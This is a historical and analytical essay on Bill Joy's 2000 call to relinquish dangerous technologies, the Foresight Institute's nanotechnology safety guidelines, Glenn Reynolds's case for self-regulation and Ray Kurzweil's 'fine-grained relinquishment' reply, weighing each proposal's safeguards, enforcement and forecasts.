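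Of the six questions that determine how strict a restriction is, Joy discussed only verification at any length. He never named an experiment or product that researchers should give up. He did not want to end genetic engineering, because he thought golden rice, a crop engineered to contain vitamin A, was probably good if developed with care. He described self-replication as the main danger, so he could have proposed a ban on machines that copy themselves outside the laboratory, a definition similar to one Forrest had already used. The biologists who called for a halt in 1974 had named two types of experiment, so their colleagues knew what to stop.

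Sid Karin, who directed an American supercomputing partnership, asked why Joy had named only these three fields when computing had already raised hard questions about privacy. He disagreed with most of Joy's analysis but welcomed the debate.

Joy was inconsistent about whom the restriction should bind. He told Salon that he was not worried about commercial companies and wanted to keep the technology away from "crazy people". He told Walker that he worried less about a James Bond villain than about an ordinary business venture with an unforeseen and disastrous result. These dangers need different rules, because a licensing agency can inspect a company, but stopping a lone attacker requires restricting what he can learn or buy.

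Joy did not specify what should trigger relinquishment. He wrote that the last chance to assert control was approaching fast, and that the breakthrough to "wild self-replication" could come as suddenly as the cloning of a mammal had. If he was right, a rule that waited for a warning sign might take effect too late, but his argument gives no way to tell whether to act in 2000, 2010 or 2030.

Joy's proposal also had no penalties. An oath does not restrain people who are willing to break it, and a whistleblower needs an authority to report to. Joy repeated the writer Richard Rhodes's suggestion that Bernard Baruch had doomed his atomic plan by adding sanctions to it, but he did not say what should replace them.

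Joy also did not set an end date or say who would decide. He wrote that people could work out what to relinquish if they could agree, "as a species", on where they were headed. When Salon asked whether an international body or scientists should be in control, he listed seven reasons why these technologies would be harder to regulate than nuclear ones, including the speed of change, the commercial value of the products and the inability to undo a release. He told Walker that society lacked the institutions for such decisions and would have to develop them.

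Dixon (2000), in the newspaper article *Manifest Technology*, observed that Joy offered few practical measures beyond relinquishment and mainly wanted to start a discussion. That is a fair defence, since a magazine essay does not have to include detailed policy proposals. But even a laboratory director who fully agreed with the essay in April 2000 would not have known which project to stop.

### Kaczynski's passage

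Early in the essay, Joy reprinted a long passage he had found in Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. It supposes that machines can do everything better than people, and considers two outcomes. In one, people let machines make more and more decisions because the results are better, until society depends on them so heavily that turning them off would amount to suicide. In the other, a small elite controls the machines and no longer needs anyone else. It might exterminate the masses or keep them content and harmless, like domestic animals.

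Kurzweil's readers learned only on turning the page that Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, had written the passage. Kaczynski's bombs had killed three people over 17 years, and one bomb had gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and "criminally insane", but he saw some merit in the passage's reasoning and felt he had to confront it. He had shown it to friends to watch their reactions when they discovered who wrote it, and his essay also quotes it before naming Kaczynski.

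This made it easy to associate Joy with Kaczynski. In *Bill Joy's Fears*, Kilty (2000) wrote that Joy called his own concerns "New Luddite" thinking and considered them well expressed in the Unabomber's manifesto. Both claims exaggerate what Joy wrote. "The New Luddite Challenge" is the heading above the quoted passage, and Joy wrote that he was not a Luddite. A 2010 post on Singularity Weblog describes a "huge outcry" that accused him of being one, but a recollection ten years later is weak evidence of how common the accusation was.

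The Kaczynski quotation also did little to support Joy's argument. It concerns gradual dependence on machines that work well, not replicators or small groups. Inspections that stopped every dangerous replicator would not have prevented the future Kaczynski described. Hans Moravec, a leading roboticist whom Joy quoted a few paragraphs later, was a better source for the claim that robots might displace people. Moravec compared humans to the South American marsupials that died out when better-adapted mammals arrived from the north.

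Kaczynski's crimes supported Joy's argument better than his writing did. He was one determined man who killed for years before anyone caught him, and Joy remarked that people were lucky he was a mathematician and not a molecular biologist.

### The forecasts in 2026

Joy thought the breakthrough to assemblers was "quite likely within the next 20 years", or by 2020. As of late 2026, nobody has built one. He also expected molecular electronics to mature quickly and become enormously lucrative by about 2010. It did not, and computers still use silicon chips. That forecast matters because Hasslacher's news about molecular electronics had led Joy to return to Drexler's work.

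Joy soon lowered his expectations for computers as well. He had expected a million-fold improvement in 30 years, which means doubling about every 18 months. In his February 2006 talk *What I'm worried about, what I'm excited about*, he predicted that a computer then costing $1,000 would cost $10 in 2020. That is a 100-fold improvement in 14 years, or about 19,000-fold in 30 years at the same pace.

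His forecast for AI has held up better. In the October 1999 talk, he said that people might create artificial intelligences that exceed their own within the next century. Six months later, he wrote in the essay that advances in computing power seemed to make an intelligent robot possible by 2030, and that a robot that makes evolved copies of itself would then be only a small step away. That date has not arrived. AI has advanced much further than molecular nanotechnology, but the leading systems are programs that run in data centres, and no robot builds copies of itself.

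AI's development also departs from Joy's claim that small groups would need no large facilities. Developers train the most capable systems on enormous numbers of specialised chips, which are much easier to find than a microscopic replicator. His claim fits better after training, because anyone can copy a finished model if its developer publishes it.

Joy gave a date for genetics only in the Salon interview, where he said that within 20 or 30 years, "probably sooner", people would be able to design new diseases and build them on their own computers. A home computer still cannot build a virus. But by 2006 he could point to a case close to his fear about knowledge. He had read in a science magazine that the 1918 influenza virus was too dangerous to send by courier, and that laboratories wanting to study it should reconstruct it themselves, which they could do because its genetic sequence was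 public.

The biological danger came closest to what Joy described, and it required neither assemblers nor intelligent robots. A worldwide inspectorate that began looking for assemblers in 2000 would have found none in its first 25 years, because none existed.

### From relinquishment to insurance and secrecy

Joy did not expect governments to act quickly. In April 2000 he told Salon that they were "a very long way from any prospect of any action", because scientists and businesses wanted no interference and governments preferred to do nothing. He had just debated Moravec and others at Stanford before about 1,000 people. Salon reported that the audience welcomed his call for limits but his fellow scientists were unconvinced. He had sent the essay to a few hundred senior people at Sun and received about 25 replies, all supportive, though he acknowledged that some who disliked it might have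 kept quiet.

He also signed a contract for a book and moved into a New York hotel, with one room full of books on the plague. He was there on 11 September 2001, and later said the attacks had not surprised him, though their time and place had. The book never appeared. In Wired's *Hope Is a Lousy Defense* (2003), Joy said he had written two manuscripts. The first was a wake-up call, which he thought people no longer needed. The second was to contain the remedies missing from the essay, but more than three years after the essay appeared, he was still not satisfied with the ones he had.

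By 2006, Joy was an investor at the venture-capital firm Kleiner Perkins. In his February talk that year and in *How much do we need to know?*, an interview with Huang (2006), he proposed making companies insure themselves against the catastrophes they might cause. A company that wanted to sell a new drug would have to convince an actuary, a specialist in calculating insurance risks, that the drug was safe, instead of getting a regulator's approval. Dangerous products would become expensive, and companies would withdraw the most expensive ones. Joy also wanted scientists, engineers and businesspeople to be personally accountable for the consequences of their work.

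Making companies pay to insure against risk gives them a reason to reduce it. But the objection to liability that Joy took from Forrest in 2000 also applies to insurance, because no insurer could pay for a pandemic that killed hundreds of millions of people. Actuaries also work from records of past losses, which don't exist for a new technology. Insurance wouldn't stop terrorists either, because they wouldn't buy it, so it suits the business accident Joy had described to Walker much better than the "crazy people" he had described to Salon.

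Joy also proposed limiting access to certain information to address deliberate misuse. His main example was the genetic sequences of dangerous viruses and bacteria, which scientists were still publishing. A few months before the talk, he and Kurzweil had written a newspaper article criticising the publication of the 1918 influenza sequence. Joy told Huang that some information had to "be handled in a different way", and that this could greatly reduce the risk without sacrificing much innovation.

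In 2000 Joy wanted to limit the pursuit of certain knowledge, which meant that nobody would do the research. In 2006 he asked for less, a limit on who could read the results. The later proposal is easier to apply because a journal editor can decide not to print a sequence. But it works only before publication, and somebody still has to decide which readers to trust.

Joy also now thought that "sensible defense" was necessary because no limit would stop every attacker, though he still said that more technology could not solve the problem by itself. His firm had raised $200 million for work on biological defence and pandemics, including new vaccines and faster tests. It had committed another $100 million to areas that included new materials, and Joy spoke enthusiastically about carbon nanotubes, so he clearly did not want to give up nanotechnology in the broad sense. He told Huang that he did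 not expect humanity to become extinct this century, "though we could make a pretty big mess".

In *The Coming Entanglement*, a recorded conversation published by Scientific American in 2012, an interviewer asked Joy whether he still worried about intelligent machines. Joy answered that he had always worried more about biology, and that it had been "easier to argue that there was a problem with three examples rather than one". This may partly be hindsight, since Joy's 2000 essay opens with Kurzweil's robots and gives at least as much space to robots and nanotechnology as to genetic engineering. But if he remembered correctly, he had asked the world to consider giving up research in three fields when his strongest fear concerned one of them.

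## The Foresight Guidelines and the case for self-regulation, 1999 to 2006

When Joy's essay appeared in April 2000, a group that wanted to build molecular nanotechnology had been drafting safety rules for it for more than a year. Its members did not think anyone could give the technology up. The law professor Glenn Reynolds recounts in *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy* (2003) that Drexler tried something close to giving it up in the 1970s, when he at first kept quiet about his idea because he feared where it might lead. Drexler then realised that others could think of it too, and later learned that the physicist Richard Feynman had anticipated the basic principles decades earlier.

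### From Monterey to version 3.7

The Foresight Institute and a sister foundation, the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, held a workshop in Monterey, California, on 19–21 February 1999. The twelve participants included Drexler, Peterson, Merkle, Reynolds and Neil Jacobstein, who chaired the sister foundation. According to Reynolds's *Environmental Regulation of Nanotechnology* (2001), they agreed that renouncing nanotechnology was impossible, even if desirable, because the work needs no large or specialised facilities and suppression would only move it to rogue nations. They thought sensible regulation and openness could still limit misuse, but that it was too early for legislation because nobody knew enough to write a good law.

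Merkle attached a draft of the group's rules to his testimony to Congress in June 1999. Jacobstein (2006) writes in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* that the participants were still debating whether the draft was ready for wide publication when Joy's essay came out. The institute invited Joy to discuss it at a workshop in May 2000, and he suggested requiring developers to buy insurance. Jacobstein worked the comments into version 3.7, and the institute announced it on 14 June as the first public version.

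Version 3.7 contains a weaker form of Joy's suggestion. It says that developers who certify their compliance "could" get discounts on their insurance, but it doesn't require anyone to be insured. Insurance requirements appear only in a list of ways to enforce some later version.

The central rule is that artificial replicators "must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment." It applies to what a machine can do, so a replicator that could live on soil and sunlight would break the rule even if it never left a sealed laboratory. This is stricter than Forrest's 1989 plan, which would have sent such a machine to a regulator for review.

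Most of the other rules are less strict. The Foresight Institute "discouraged" evolution inside a self-replicating manufacturing system and asked developers to "attempt to consider" environmental effects. Anyone could have the products of molecular nanotechnology unless this threatened global security, but only "responsible actors" who had agreed to the Guidelines should get the means to develop new ones. Those who refused should, if possible, lose access to patents, technology and markets. The Guidelines do not specify who would decide which actors are responsible.

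### How the safeguards would work

Version 3.7 listed several ways to build the central rule into a machine. One was a broadcast architecture, in which the replicator has arms and a receiver but carries no complete instructions. A central transmitter sends it each step, and it stops building when the signal stops, so a machine that drifts out of range poses little danger. Inspectors could also watch one transmitter instead of billions of microscopic machines. However, somebody could build a second transmitter or redesign the machine to store its own instructions.

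Another safeguard is to make the replicator depend on a single artificial fuel or on artificial "vitamins", neither found in nature. The replicator could not make its own vitamin, just as people can't make vitamin C, and without it could not finish a copy of itself. Biologists at Asilomar had chosen weakened bacteria for much the same reason. The protection lasts as long as the substance is absent outside and the machine cannot change to do without it.

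Designers could also route the control signals through the whole device, so that nobody could cut out one useful part and run it separately.

Termination dates, programmed dates on which a machine stops working, are less convincing. On Drexler's figures, a replicator with enough raw material becomes a ton of replicators in less than a day, so a date a week away would come too late. Every copy must also inherit the same date, because if each one started a fresh 24-hour clock, the machines would never die out. A limit on generations, which Forrest had proposed and Reynolds also mentions, suits fast replicators better because it caps their number however quickly they copy.

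Audit trails are records of what each system has built and when. They could help investigators trace an escaped replicator to its maker, which gives an honest developer a reason to be careful. They prevent nothing by themselves, though, and a dishonest developer would leave them out.

### Scrambling the blueprint

Under version 3.7, developers should encrypt the instructions of any replicator that carries its own, so that "any replication error will randomize its blueprint". This is meant to prevent the replicator from evolving.

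Suppose a blueprint is a million bits long, the machine stores it unencrypted, and one bit goes wrong during copying. The rest of the new machine's blueprint is still correct. Usually the error will do nothing or break the machine. Very occasionally it might help, for example by letting the machine use a natural substance in place of its artificial vitamin. That machine would pass the altered blueprint to its copies, which could spread and pick up further changes, much as bacteria become resistant to antibiotics.

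Now suppose the blueprint is encrypted so that every bit of the decoded version depends on every bit of the stored one. The same single error now makes about half of the decoded bits wrong, which destroys the design. Even if a machine needed only 1,000 of the million bits to be right, the chance of getting them all right at random would be 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁰¹. The faulty copy therefore builds nothing that works and has no descendants. Evolution needs small changes that leave most of a design intact, and this encryption rules them out.

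Many common encryption methods work on blocks of 128 bits, and an error in one block scrambles little beyond it. Designers would therefore have to choose a method in which an error anywhere scrambles the whole blueprint.

Encryption also preserves a dangerous design as faithfully as a safe one, so a replicator that can already live outdoors will still be able to. It protects well against accidental evolution but much less well against a capable saboteur, because a machine that reads its own blueprint must contain the key. Somebody who captured one and extracted the key could decode the blueprint, change it and encrypt it again.

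Freitas and Merkle report that the physicist Freeman Dyson found encryption the most interesting idea in the Guidelines. He wondered whether living cells had evolved something like it to stop viruses taking them over. He thought the Guidelines "a bit too cautious", but noted that people could relax them later, as biologists had done with their own guidelines.

All these safeguards work only if the designer wants to use them. Reynolds wrote in 2003 that the real problem with nanotechnology was abuse rather than accident. By 2006 Jacobstein accepted that a sophisticated and determined adversary could get around most guidelines and built-in controls.

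### Enforcement without a treaty

Version 3.7 of the Foresight Guidelines expected later versions to become specific enough to support enforceable law. It listed several means of enforcement: certification of laboratories, random open inspections, pressure from professional societies, insurance requirements and stiff penalties. It conceded that enforcement would be imperfect, but hoped that unpredictable inspections and swift, predictable punishment would deter most people. None of this was in force in 2000. Reynolds described the document as guidelines for writing regulations rather than regulations themselves.

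The Foresight Guidelines declined to endorse a treaty, but granted that both sides had reasonable arguments. The main concern was that only the United States and other rule-following nations would obey one. The Guidelines argued that a 100 per cent effective ban could in theory avoid the risks, but that a 99.99 per cent effective ban would leave development to the 0.01 per cent who evaded it. Reynolds later repeated the argument with 99.999 per cent, and claimed that such a ban would "likely do just as much harm" as having none.

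The percentages are rhetorical, but working through them shows what the argument assumes. Suppose 10,000 equally good laboratories would need ten years to build an assembler, or 100,000 laboratory-years of work. A ban that stopped 99.99 per cent of this work would leave one laboratory, which would need 100,000 years at the same rate. This overstates the difficulty, since 10,000 laboratories would duplicate much of each other's work and one brilliant team may be worth hundreds of ordinary ones. Still, a laboratory that evaded the ban would have to be thousands of times more productive than average to finish within a lifetime. A government with a tenth of the world's capacity might finish in a century or less, but a ban that missed it would be only 90 per cent effective.

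The argument grows stronger as neighbouring sciences advance. A ban on assemblers would leave biochemists, chip makers and microscope builders free to continue, and their work would leave less to do before someone could build one. Reynolds thought in 2001 that most of the conceptual work was already done and the rest was engineering. If permitted research eventually supplies everything except the last step, a single hidden laboratory may be enough to complete it. An imperfect ban would therefore delay assemblers a good deal if imposed early, but much less near the end.

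The same arithmetic applies to the Guidelines. If 99.99 per cent of developers fit the safeguards, the other 0.01 per cent can still build a replicator that lives in the wild, using tools and knowledge that everyone else has been improving. The Guidelines would answer that the law-abiding majority would by then have defences. So the case against an imperfect ban depends on whether defences like the active shields Drexler proposed in 1986 would work. If they would, a ban that stops careful people from building them could be worse than no ban. Otherwise, it is better for fewer people to have the technology, and even an imperfect ban limits the number more than voluntary rules do.

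Biological weapons are the obvious test. Version 3.7 suggests that moral repugnance may have held back their development and use although they are relatively easy to make, which is hard to reconcile with its own argument. Reynolds found it comforting that many nations had possessed these weapons for decades without significant military use, while Jacobstein pointed to massive violations of the Biological Weapons Convention from its earliest days. The treaty failed to stop a large secret programme, but the programme did not produce the disaster that the 99.99 per cent argument would lead one to expect.

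### Reynolds's three futures

Reynolds gave the fullest legal defence of self-regulation in his 2003 article in volume 17 of the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*. He had helped to write the Guidelines, so he was not a neutral judge of them. He compared prohibition, restriction to the military, and modest regulation of civilian research.

Reynolds found four problems with prohibition, which he called definition, concealment, bureaucracy and perfection. The first two were close to the objections of Drexler and Forrest, who had found no clear line between forbidden and permitted research, and no way for inspectors to detect the forbidden kind. Reynolds added that the main tools were computers and scanning microscopes, which were inexpensive and which researchers often built themselves. He thought distinctive equipment would appear only when it was too late for a ban. The bureaucracy problem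 was that officials would have to approve any work that bordered on the forbidden kind, which would slow honest researchers and hardly affect anyone working in secret. The fourth problem, perfection, was the 99.999 per cent argument.

Reynolds also objected on legal grounds to Joy's wish to limit the pursuit of certain knowledge. The US government can regulate experiments for safety, but he doubted that it could forbid research purely to prevent people from learning something, because the First Amendment protects speech. But he accepted that halting a specific kind of work might one day be right, as it had been in early biotechnology.

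Reynolds took military restriction more seriously because he thought it might work for a time. The government could draw researchers into classified projects and make private work difficult. His model was the Atomic Energy Act, under which some information is "born classified", or secret from the moment someone thinks of it. In late 1953 a scientist who had left the atomic programme wrote to the Atomic Energy Commission asking for a safe to lock up weapons calculations he had been doing in his own laboratory. The letter caused turmoil because he no longer had a security clearance and it had been illegal for him to create the information.

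Such rules would be harder to apply to nanotechnology, where more people have the knowledge and experiments are easier to start. Reynolds also expected secret military devices to be less reliable than civilian ones, because fewer people would test them for faults. He disliked the idea of the Pentagon controlling a cure for cancer or ageing. But he thought military restriction less risky than prohibition, because secrecy might make a country fall behind a rival, but a ban would leave it helpless.

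Reynolds preferred modest regulation modeled on the NIH guidelines for recombinant DNA. Laboratories would have to contain replicators and design them so that they could not reproduce if they escaped. For riskier work, the government might license only dependable professionals and control exports. He considered professional ethics most important, because colleagues notice misconduct that an official would miss. He also warned that strict rules can be self-defeating. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein had found that the US workplace safety agency, which had to regulate toxic substances very stringently, had regulated only ten of them.

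Reynolds held prohibition to a stricter standard than regulation. He rejected prohibition because a few rogue states would evade it, but he accepted that licences and export controls would give incomplete protection, and a rogue state would ignore professional ethics too. Joy had made the opposite mistake when he required shields, but not relinquishment, to be perfect. The case for modest regulation also relies heavily on biotechnology, whose clean safety record is weak evidence for any set of rules. Reynolds himself noted that by 2003 scientists could synthesise viruses in ordinary laboratories, and he thought this danger was perhaps more immediate than any from nanotechnology.

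His criticisms of prohibition are more convincing than his case for the alternative. In particular, nobody had written a definition that covered the dangerous work without also covering much of chemistry.

### Scorecards, and factories without replicators

The Guidelines changed a good deal after 2000. In October 2004, the Foresight Institute's version 4 turned them into three scorecards, for professionals, industry and government. An organisation would give itself up to five points for each rule, with a maximum of 40 for the first two scorecards and 55 for the third.

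Version 4 also adopted Drexler's newer view that molecular manufacturing does not need self-replicating machines. Small specialised tools would make parts, and larger machines would assemble them, as in an ordinary factory. A machine removed from such a factory would be "as inert as a light bulb pulled from its socket". The rule for developers became simpler. Developers should design manufacturing systems without replicators, and avoid replicators elsewhere except in approved and controlled circumstances.

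By version 6 of the guidelines, in April 2006, Jacobstein distinguished existing nanomaterials from future manufacturing systems, and both from "autonomous replicators", which contain all the machinery and instructions needed to copy themselves. A machine with a broadcast architecture lacks the instructions, so it does not meet the definition. The guidelines could therefore allow controlled replicating systems in medicine and environmental monitoring, which Jacobstein thought responsible organisations could make "arbitrarily safe".

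He was less optimistic about everyone else. He thought terrorists could, with considerable difficulty, engineer a replicator that spread in the wild, so the world would need some kind of immune system against it. He admitted that a skilled attacker might turn the immune system on itself, a concern similar to Joy's objection to shields.

The passage on treaties became longer and slightly more favorable to them. Jacobstein warned that existing arms-control treaties might not cover weapons based on molecular nanotechnology, and said it might be appropriate in some cases to add particular weapons uses to them. He expected better sensors to make verification easier, at least when inspectors had better technology than the people they inspected. The participants still did not endorse any treaty. The claims for self-regulation also became stronger. Version 4 said that professional norms "may be,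 in some instances," as effective as law in preventing unsafe practices, and version 6 called them "at least as effective", though Jacobstein offered no new evidence for the change.

### Criticism and adoption

Martine Rothblatt, a lawyer who had founded satellite businesses and ran a biotechnology company, turned the Guidelines into a flowchart for a lecture in July 2005. It appeared in the first issue of *The Journal of Geoethical Nanotechnology* (Vita-More, Rothblatt and Blumberg, 2006). The chart first sorts technologies by whether they replicate themselves. A technology that does not may go ahead if it is ecologically healthy and does not threaten national security. One that does must stay in a controlled environment, leave an audit trail and belong to an ethical operator. Failing either of the first two tests means a ban.

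Rothblatt pointed out that the Guidelines let an organisation score itself but did not say what it should do with the score. Their authors wanted both detailed rules and minimal regulation, but in her experience as a lawyer, rules grow longer as they become more specific. Nearly half of the Guidelines concerned self-replication, which their authors by then considered unnecessary. The Guidelines also banned every replicator in the open environment, including one that might help after a tsunami.

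Rothblatt proposed a treaty organisation called IntelRep, which would have the exclusive right to make replicators worldwide. She modelled it on Intelsat, the international satellite body. Countries would own shares in it, prosecute anyone at home who infringed its monopoly, and let it monitor their nanotechnology companies. It would run competing laboratories on several continents and sell the products. Kurzweil liked the plan, partly because he thought a defence against replicators would eventually have to replicate too in order to reach every outbreak in time.

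IntelRep would at least have made somebody responsible for enforcement, but its inspectors would have faced the same problem of hidden laboratories that had turned the Foresight group against a treaty. Rothblatt also wanted the organisation to earn profits so that its managers would be willing to take risks. That willingness is a questionable quality in the only body overseeing a technology that might destroy the biosphere.

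James Lewis (2009) made the more basic criticism that self-replicating nanotechnology was decades away, and that none of the work needed in the next ten years depended on having rules about escaped replicators. Asilomar had been necessary, he argued, because recombinant DNA already existed and biologists had to show that they could use it safely. He also thought that the attention to replication distracted people from a harder problem, the behaviour of whatever intelligence controlled the machines. Forrest would have answered that rules must be ready before the first assembler exists. That is reasonable, but rules are hard to test before anyone needs them, and people can easily ignore them.

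There is little record of anyone adopting the Guidelines. Zyvex, a nanotechnology company in Texas, became the first corporate supporter in June 2000, but it employed both Merkle and Freitas, who had helped draft them. Its chief executive, Jim Von Ehr, wanted grant-making agencies, "even military ones", to require a pledge to follow the Guidelines before funding advanced work, according to the Foresight Institute's *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000). This would have given the Guidelines the same force as the NIH rules. No agency is known to have required the pledge, and there were few grants for such work. The New Atlantis' *Nanoethics as a Discipline?* reported after 2006 that no federal research money had gone to nanomachines of this kind.

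Companies that engineered living replicators followed a bioethics statement that Freitas and Merkle judged considerably less restrictive than the Foresight Guidelines, which covered machines that did not exist.

Congress came closest to using the Guidelines in 2003. Peterson and Kurzweil testified to the House Science Committee that April, and according to Freitas and Merkle, the Guidelines then helped shape an amendment to a nanotechnology research bill. The House version, which passed on 7 May, called for a study within six years of whether standards were needed for self-replicating machines, their release and their encryption. The study would have produced a report but imposed no duty on any laboratory.

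Jacobstein conceded in version 6 that open discussion of long-term risks and possible regulation had "made acceptance difficult". The Foresight Institute also took part in the International Organization for Standardization's work on nanotechnology from July 2005, with Forrest as its representative. In *Foresight's Standards for Molecular Nanosystems*, he called the process "glacial". After three years, the committee had not ratified a definition of "nanotechnology".

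## Kurzweil's reply to Joy and what the two agreed on, 2000 to 2005

Ray Kurzweil replied to Joy in *Promise and Peril* (2000), an article for the magazine *Interactive Week*, four months after the Foresight Guidelines became public. He accepted most of what Joy had written about the danger but rejected his remedy. Kurzweil agreed that people should give some things up, and he cited the Guidelines' rule against replicators that can live in nature as an example, but he opposed giving up a whole field such as nanotechnology.

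### Agreement about the danger

Kurzweil had helped to alarm Joy, and he wrote that he often ended up defending Joy against people who thought the technologies impossible. He did so again in *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, an exchange with Michael Dertouzos of MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science. Dertouzos thought that nobody could predict where technologies were heading well enough to justify giving one up. Kurzweil answered that a machine can be dangerous without being as intelligent as a person, since computer viruses copy themselves without being very intelligent. He expected self-replicating nanotechnology to be feasible in the 2020s, if not sooner.

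Kurzweil based this confidence on growth rates. He thought people underestimate the distant future because they assume progress will continue at today's pace, whereas he believed the pace was doubling about every ten years. He concluded that the 21st century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. Counting each decade at its final rate gives roughly that total (10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460). Counting each decade at its starting rate gives half as much.

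Dertouzos objected that the number of transistors on a chip grows exponentially, but the people who use them hardly change. Word processors had not produced better writing than Descartes's. Also, even if technology as a whole makes 20,000 years of progress in a century, nobody can use that general rate to predict when, or whether, someone will build a particular invention such as an assembler.

### Three levels of relinquishment

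Since Kurzweil and Joy agreed about the danger, Kurzweil thought the real issue was how much to give up. He distinguished three levels:

- **All technology.** This was Theodore Kaczynski's position, and Kurzweil considered it neither desirable nor feasible.
- **Whole fields.** He used nanotechnology as his example and attributed this position to Joy.
- **Narrow, specified capabilities.** He called this "fine-grained" relinquishment and supported it.

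A fine-grained ban would forbid only certain machines, such as a replicator that can copy itself using materials from the natural environment. A laboratory developing tiny particles that find and kill cancer cells could stay open, whereas a ban on all nanotechnology would close it.

Kurzweil repeated and extended the argument in testimony to the House Science Committee on 9 April 2003, at a hearing partly inspired by Joy's essay. In the hearing record, *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (House Committee on Science, 2003), he also named the environmentalist Bill McKibben as an advocate of broad relinquishment. McKibben had asked environmentalists to consider the idea that the world has enough wealth and technology and should not pursue more. Kurzweil replied that this ignored the suffering that further progress could relieve.

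### The case against giving up whole fields

Kurzweil argued that nobody could give up nanotechnology because it was the result of engineers everywhere making things smaller, for hundreds of different reasons, rather than a separate field. He told Congress that typical components were shrinking in length by a factor of 5.6 every decade. At that rate, a part 100 nanometres long in 2003 would be about 3 nanometres long in 2023, and most technology would be nanotechnology.

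The meaning of "nanotechnology" changes during this argument. The longer text of *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, which Kurzweil (2003) put on his website, says that electronics already counted as nanotechnology under some definitions, because its key features were smaller than 100 nanometres. But Joy was afraid of replicators, and chips do not copy themselves, so a country could ban replicators without affecting its chip factories. Kurzweil's argument works against a ban on all nanoscale technology, which would stop a large part of industry, but it is much weaker against a ban on molecular nanotechnology, which almost nobody was funding.

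Kurzweil also argued that the benefits and dangers of technology are too entangled to separate. He quoted a passage on how modern medicine depends on chemistry, physics, computer science and a rich economy, so that nobody can remove the "bad" parts of technology and keep the "good" ones. He then revealed that Kaczynski had written it. Kurzweil agreed with him about the entanglement but, unlike Kaczynski, thought technology was worth having.

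This passage is awkward for Kurzweil to rely on, because fine-grained relinquishment means removing some bad parts and keeping the good ones. He could answer that regulators can separate finished products even when the knowledge behind them is entangled. For example, the chemistry behind a cancer drug may also help somebody build a replicator, but a regulator can still tell the two apart. That answer rescues his position, but it also means that dangerous knowledge keeps growing while only its final use is forbidden.

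Kurzweil next argued that a broad ban would push work underground, where it would continue "unimpeded by ethics or regulation" and terrorists would have a monopoly on the expertise. Drexler and the Foresight group had argued much the same, and his version has the same weakness. A hidden group without journals, grants or commercial suppliers would progress far more slowly than an open field, and Kurzweil did not discuss how much slower underground work would be.

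Terrorists would ignore a fine-grained ban too, so Kurzweil's argument, like the Foresight group's, depends on whether honest researchers could build good enough defences. He argued separately that they could.

Kurzweil also asked whether anyone would tell millions of people with cancer that researchers were cancelling all bioengineered treatments because somebody might misuse the same techniques. He reminded Congress that life expectancy in 1800 was 37 years, and said that relinquishing technological progress would be "economic suicide" for a company or nation. But Joy had not proposed cancelling every such treatment, and had acknowledged that genetic engineering might soon treat or cure most diseases. The economic argument is strongest against a country that acts alone. If every country gave up the same work, all would lose the income from it, but none would fall behind the others.

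The lives lost by waiting matter, but they have to be weighed against the lives that waiting might save. Suppose that a ten-year delay leads to six million deaths a year, about as many as cancer caused in 2000, for a total of 60 million. In a world of six billion people, lowering the chance that everyone dies by one percentage point also saves 60 million lives on average. On these invented figures, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than one point, even without counting future generations. Kurzweil gave humanity only a "better than even" chance of coming through, so the risk was large by his own estimate. His case depends on the claim that a ban would not reduce that risk, and he can't establish this from the number of cancer patients.

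### What Kurzweil was willing to restrict

Kurzweil supported two bans in *Promise and Peril*. The first was the Foresight rule against machines that can replicate in a natural environment. The second covered any artificial replicator that carries its own copying instructions, so every replicator would have to receive them from outside through a broadcast architecture. The second ban went further than version 3.7 of the Guidelines, which let a replicator carry its own instructions if the developer encrypted them.

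He noted that a broadcast architecture was impossible in ordinary biology, because a bacterium carries its own DNA. In this respect nanotechnology could be safer than biotechnology. He hoped that engineers would eventually replace the DNA inside living cells with a nanoscale device that received its instructions from outside.

These bans are much clearer than anything in Joy's essay, because a laboratory director could tell from them which machine not to build. But Kurzweil presented them as part of engineers' professional ethics and set no penalty for ignoring them. He also wanted regulators, technological "immune" responses and computer-assisted police surveillance. He pointed out that intelligence agencies were already using software to pick out words in a large volume of telephone calls, and he expected balancing privacy and protection to be a profound challenge.

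The surveillance in Kurzweil's own plan weakens one of his objections to Joy. In the website version of his testimony, he wrote that giving up nanotechnology would mean giving up nearly all technology, which would require a "Brave New World totalitarian scenario". But under his plan, the police would have to watch more people as more people became able to build something dangerous, and he wanted the underlying knowledge to keep spreading.

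Joy, by contrast, told Wired in 2003 that people might have to give up some of the power of high technology to keep their civil liberties. He also thought centralised schemes such as Total Information Awareness, a US government surveillance programme, did not work. He wanted scientists to police themselves and hoped international organisations would take the lead in promoting ethical research.

By 2003 Kurzweil was also more open about the weaknesses of built-in safeguards. In written testimony to the House Committee on Science, he described a contest between a designer and a saboteur. The designer gives each replicator too little memory to hold the full instructions, so it cannot pass them on to its copies. The saboteur adds memory. The designer then encrypts the instructions and makes them expire, and the saboteur breaks the encryption, as people had already done with music files. Kurzweil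 thought the safeguards would probably prevent accidents, but that any protection would work only up to a certain level of sophistication, and that defenders would have to stay one or more steps ahead of deliberate attackers.

Kurzweil thought medical regulation was making it harder to develop defences against biological attack, because scientists needed approval at every step of developing a vaccine or an antiviral drug, while terrorists could develop pathogens without going to the US Food and Drug Administration. He complained that one death in a gene-therapy trial could temporarily halt all such research. He wanted faster approval and far more money for defence, beginning with drugs that would work against many different viruses. But he thought it was too early to build specific defences against nanotechnology, because engineers had only a general idea of the threats.

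### The computer-virus analogy

Kurzweil's main evidence that defences could keep up was the history of computer viruses. When viruses first appeared, people feared they would become sophisticated enough to destroy the networks they infected. Programmers responded by developing antivirus software and repairing weaknesses as attackers found them. In 2000 Kurzweil estimated that the damage from viruses was much less than 0.1 per cent of the benefit from computers and networks. He told Congress in 2003 that viruses were still only a nuisance, although the software industry was unregulated and did not certify its practitioners.

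Kurzweil thought the fact that computer viruses rarely kill anyone made his case stronger, not weaker. People release them casually, and society responds in a fairly relaxed way, because they seem harmless. Fewer people would want to release a replicator that could kill on a large scale, and governments would work much harder to stop it. He added in 2003 that some software already protected lives, for example in aircraft and intensive-care units.

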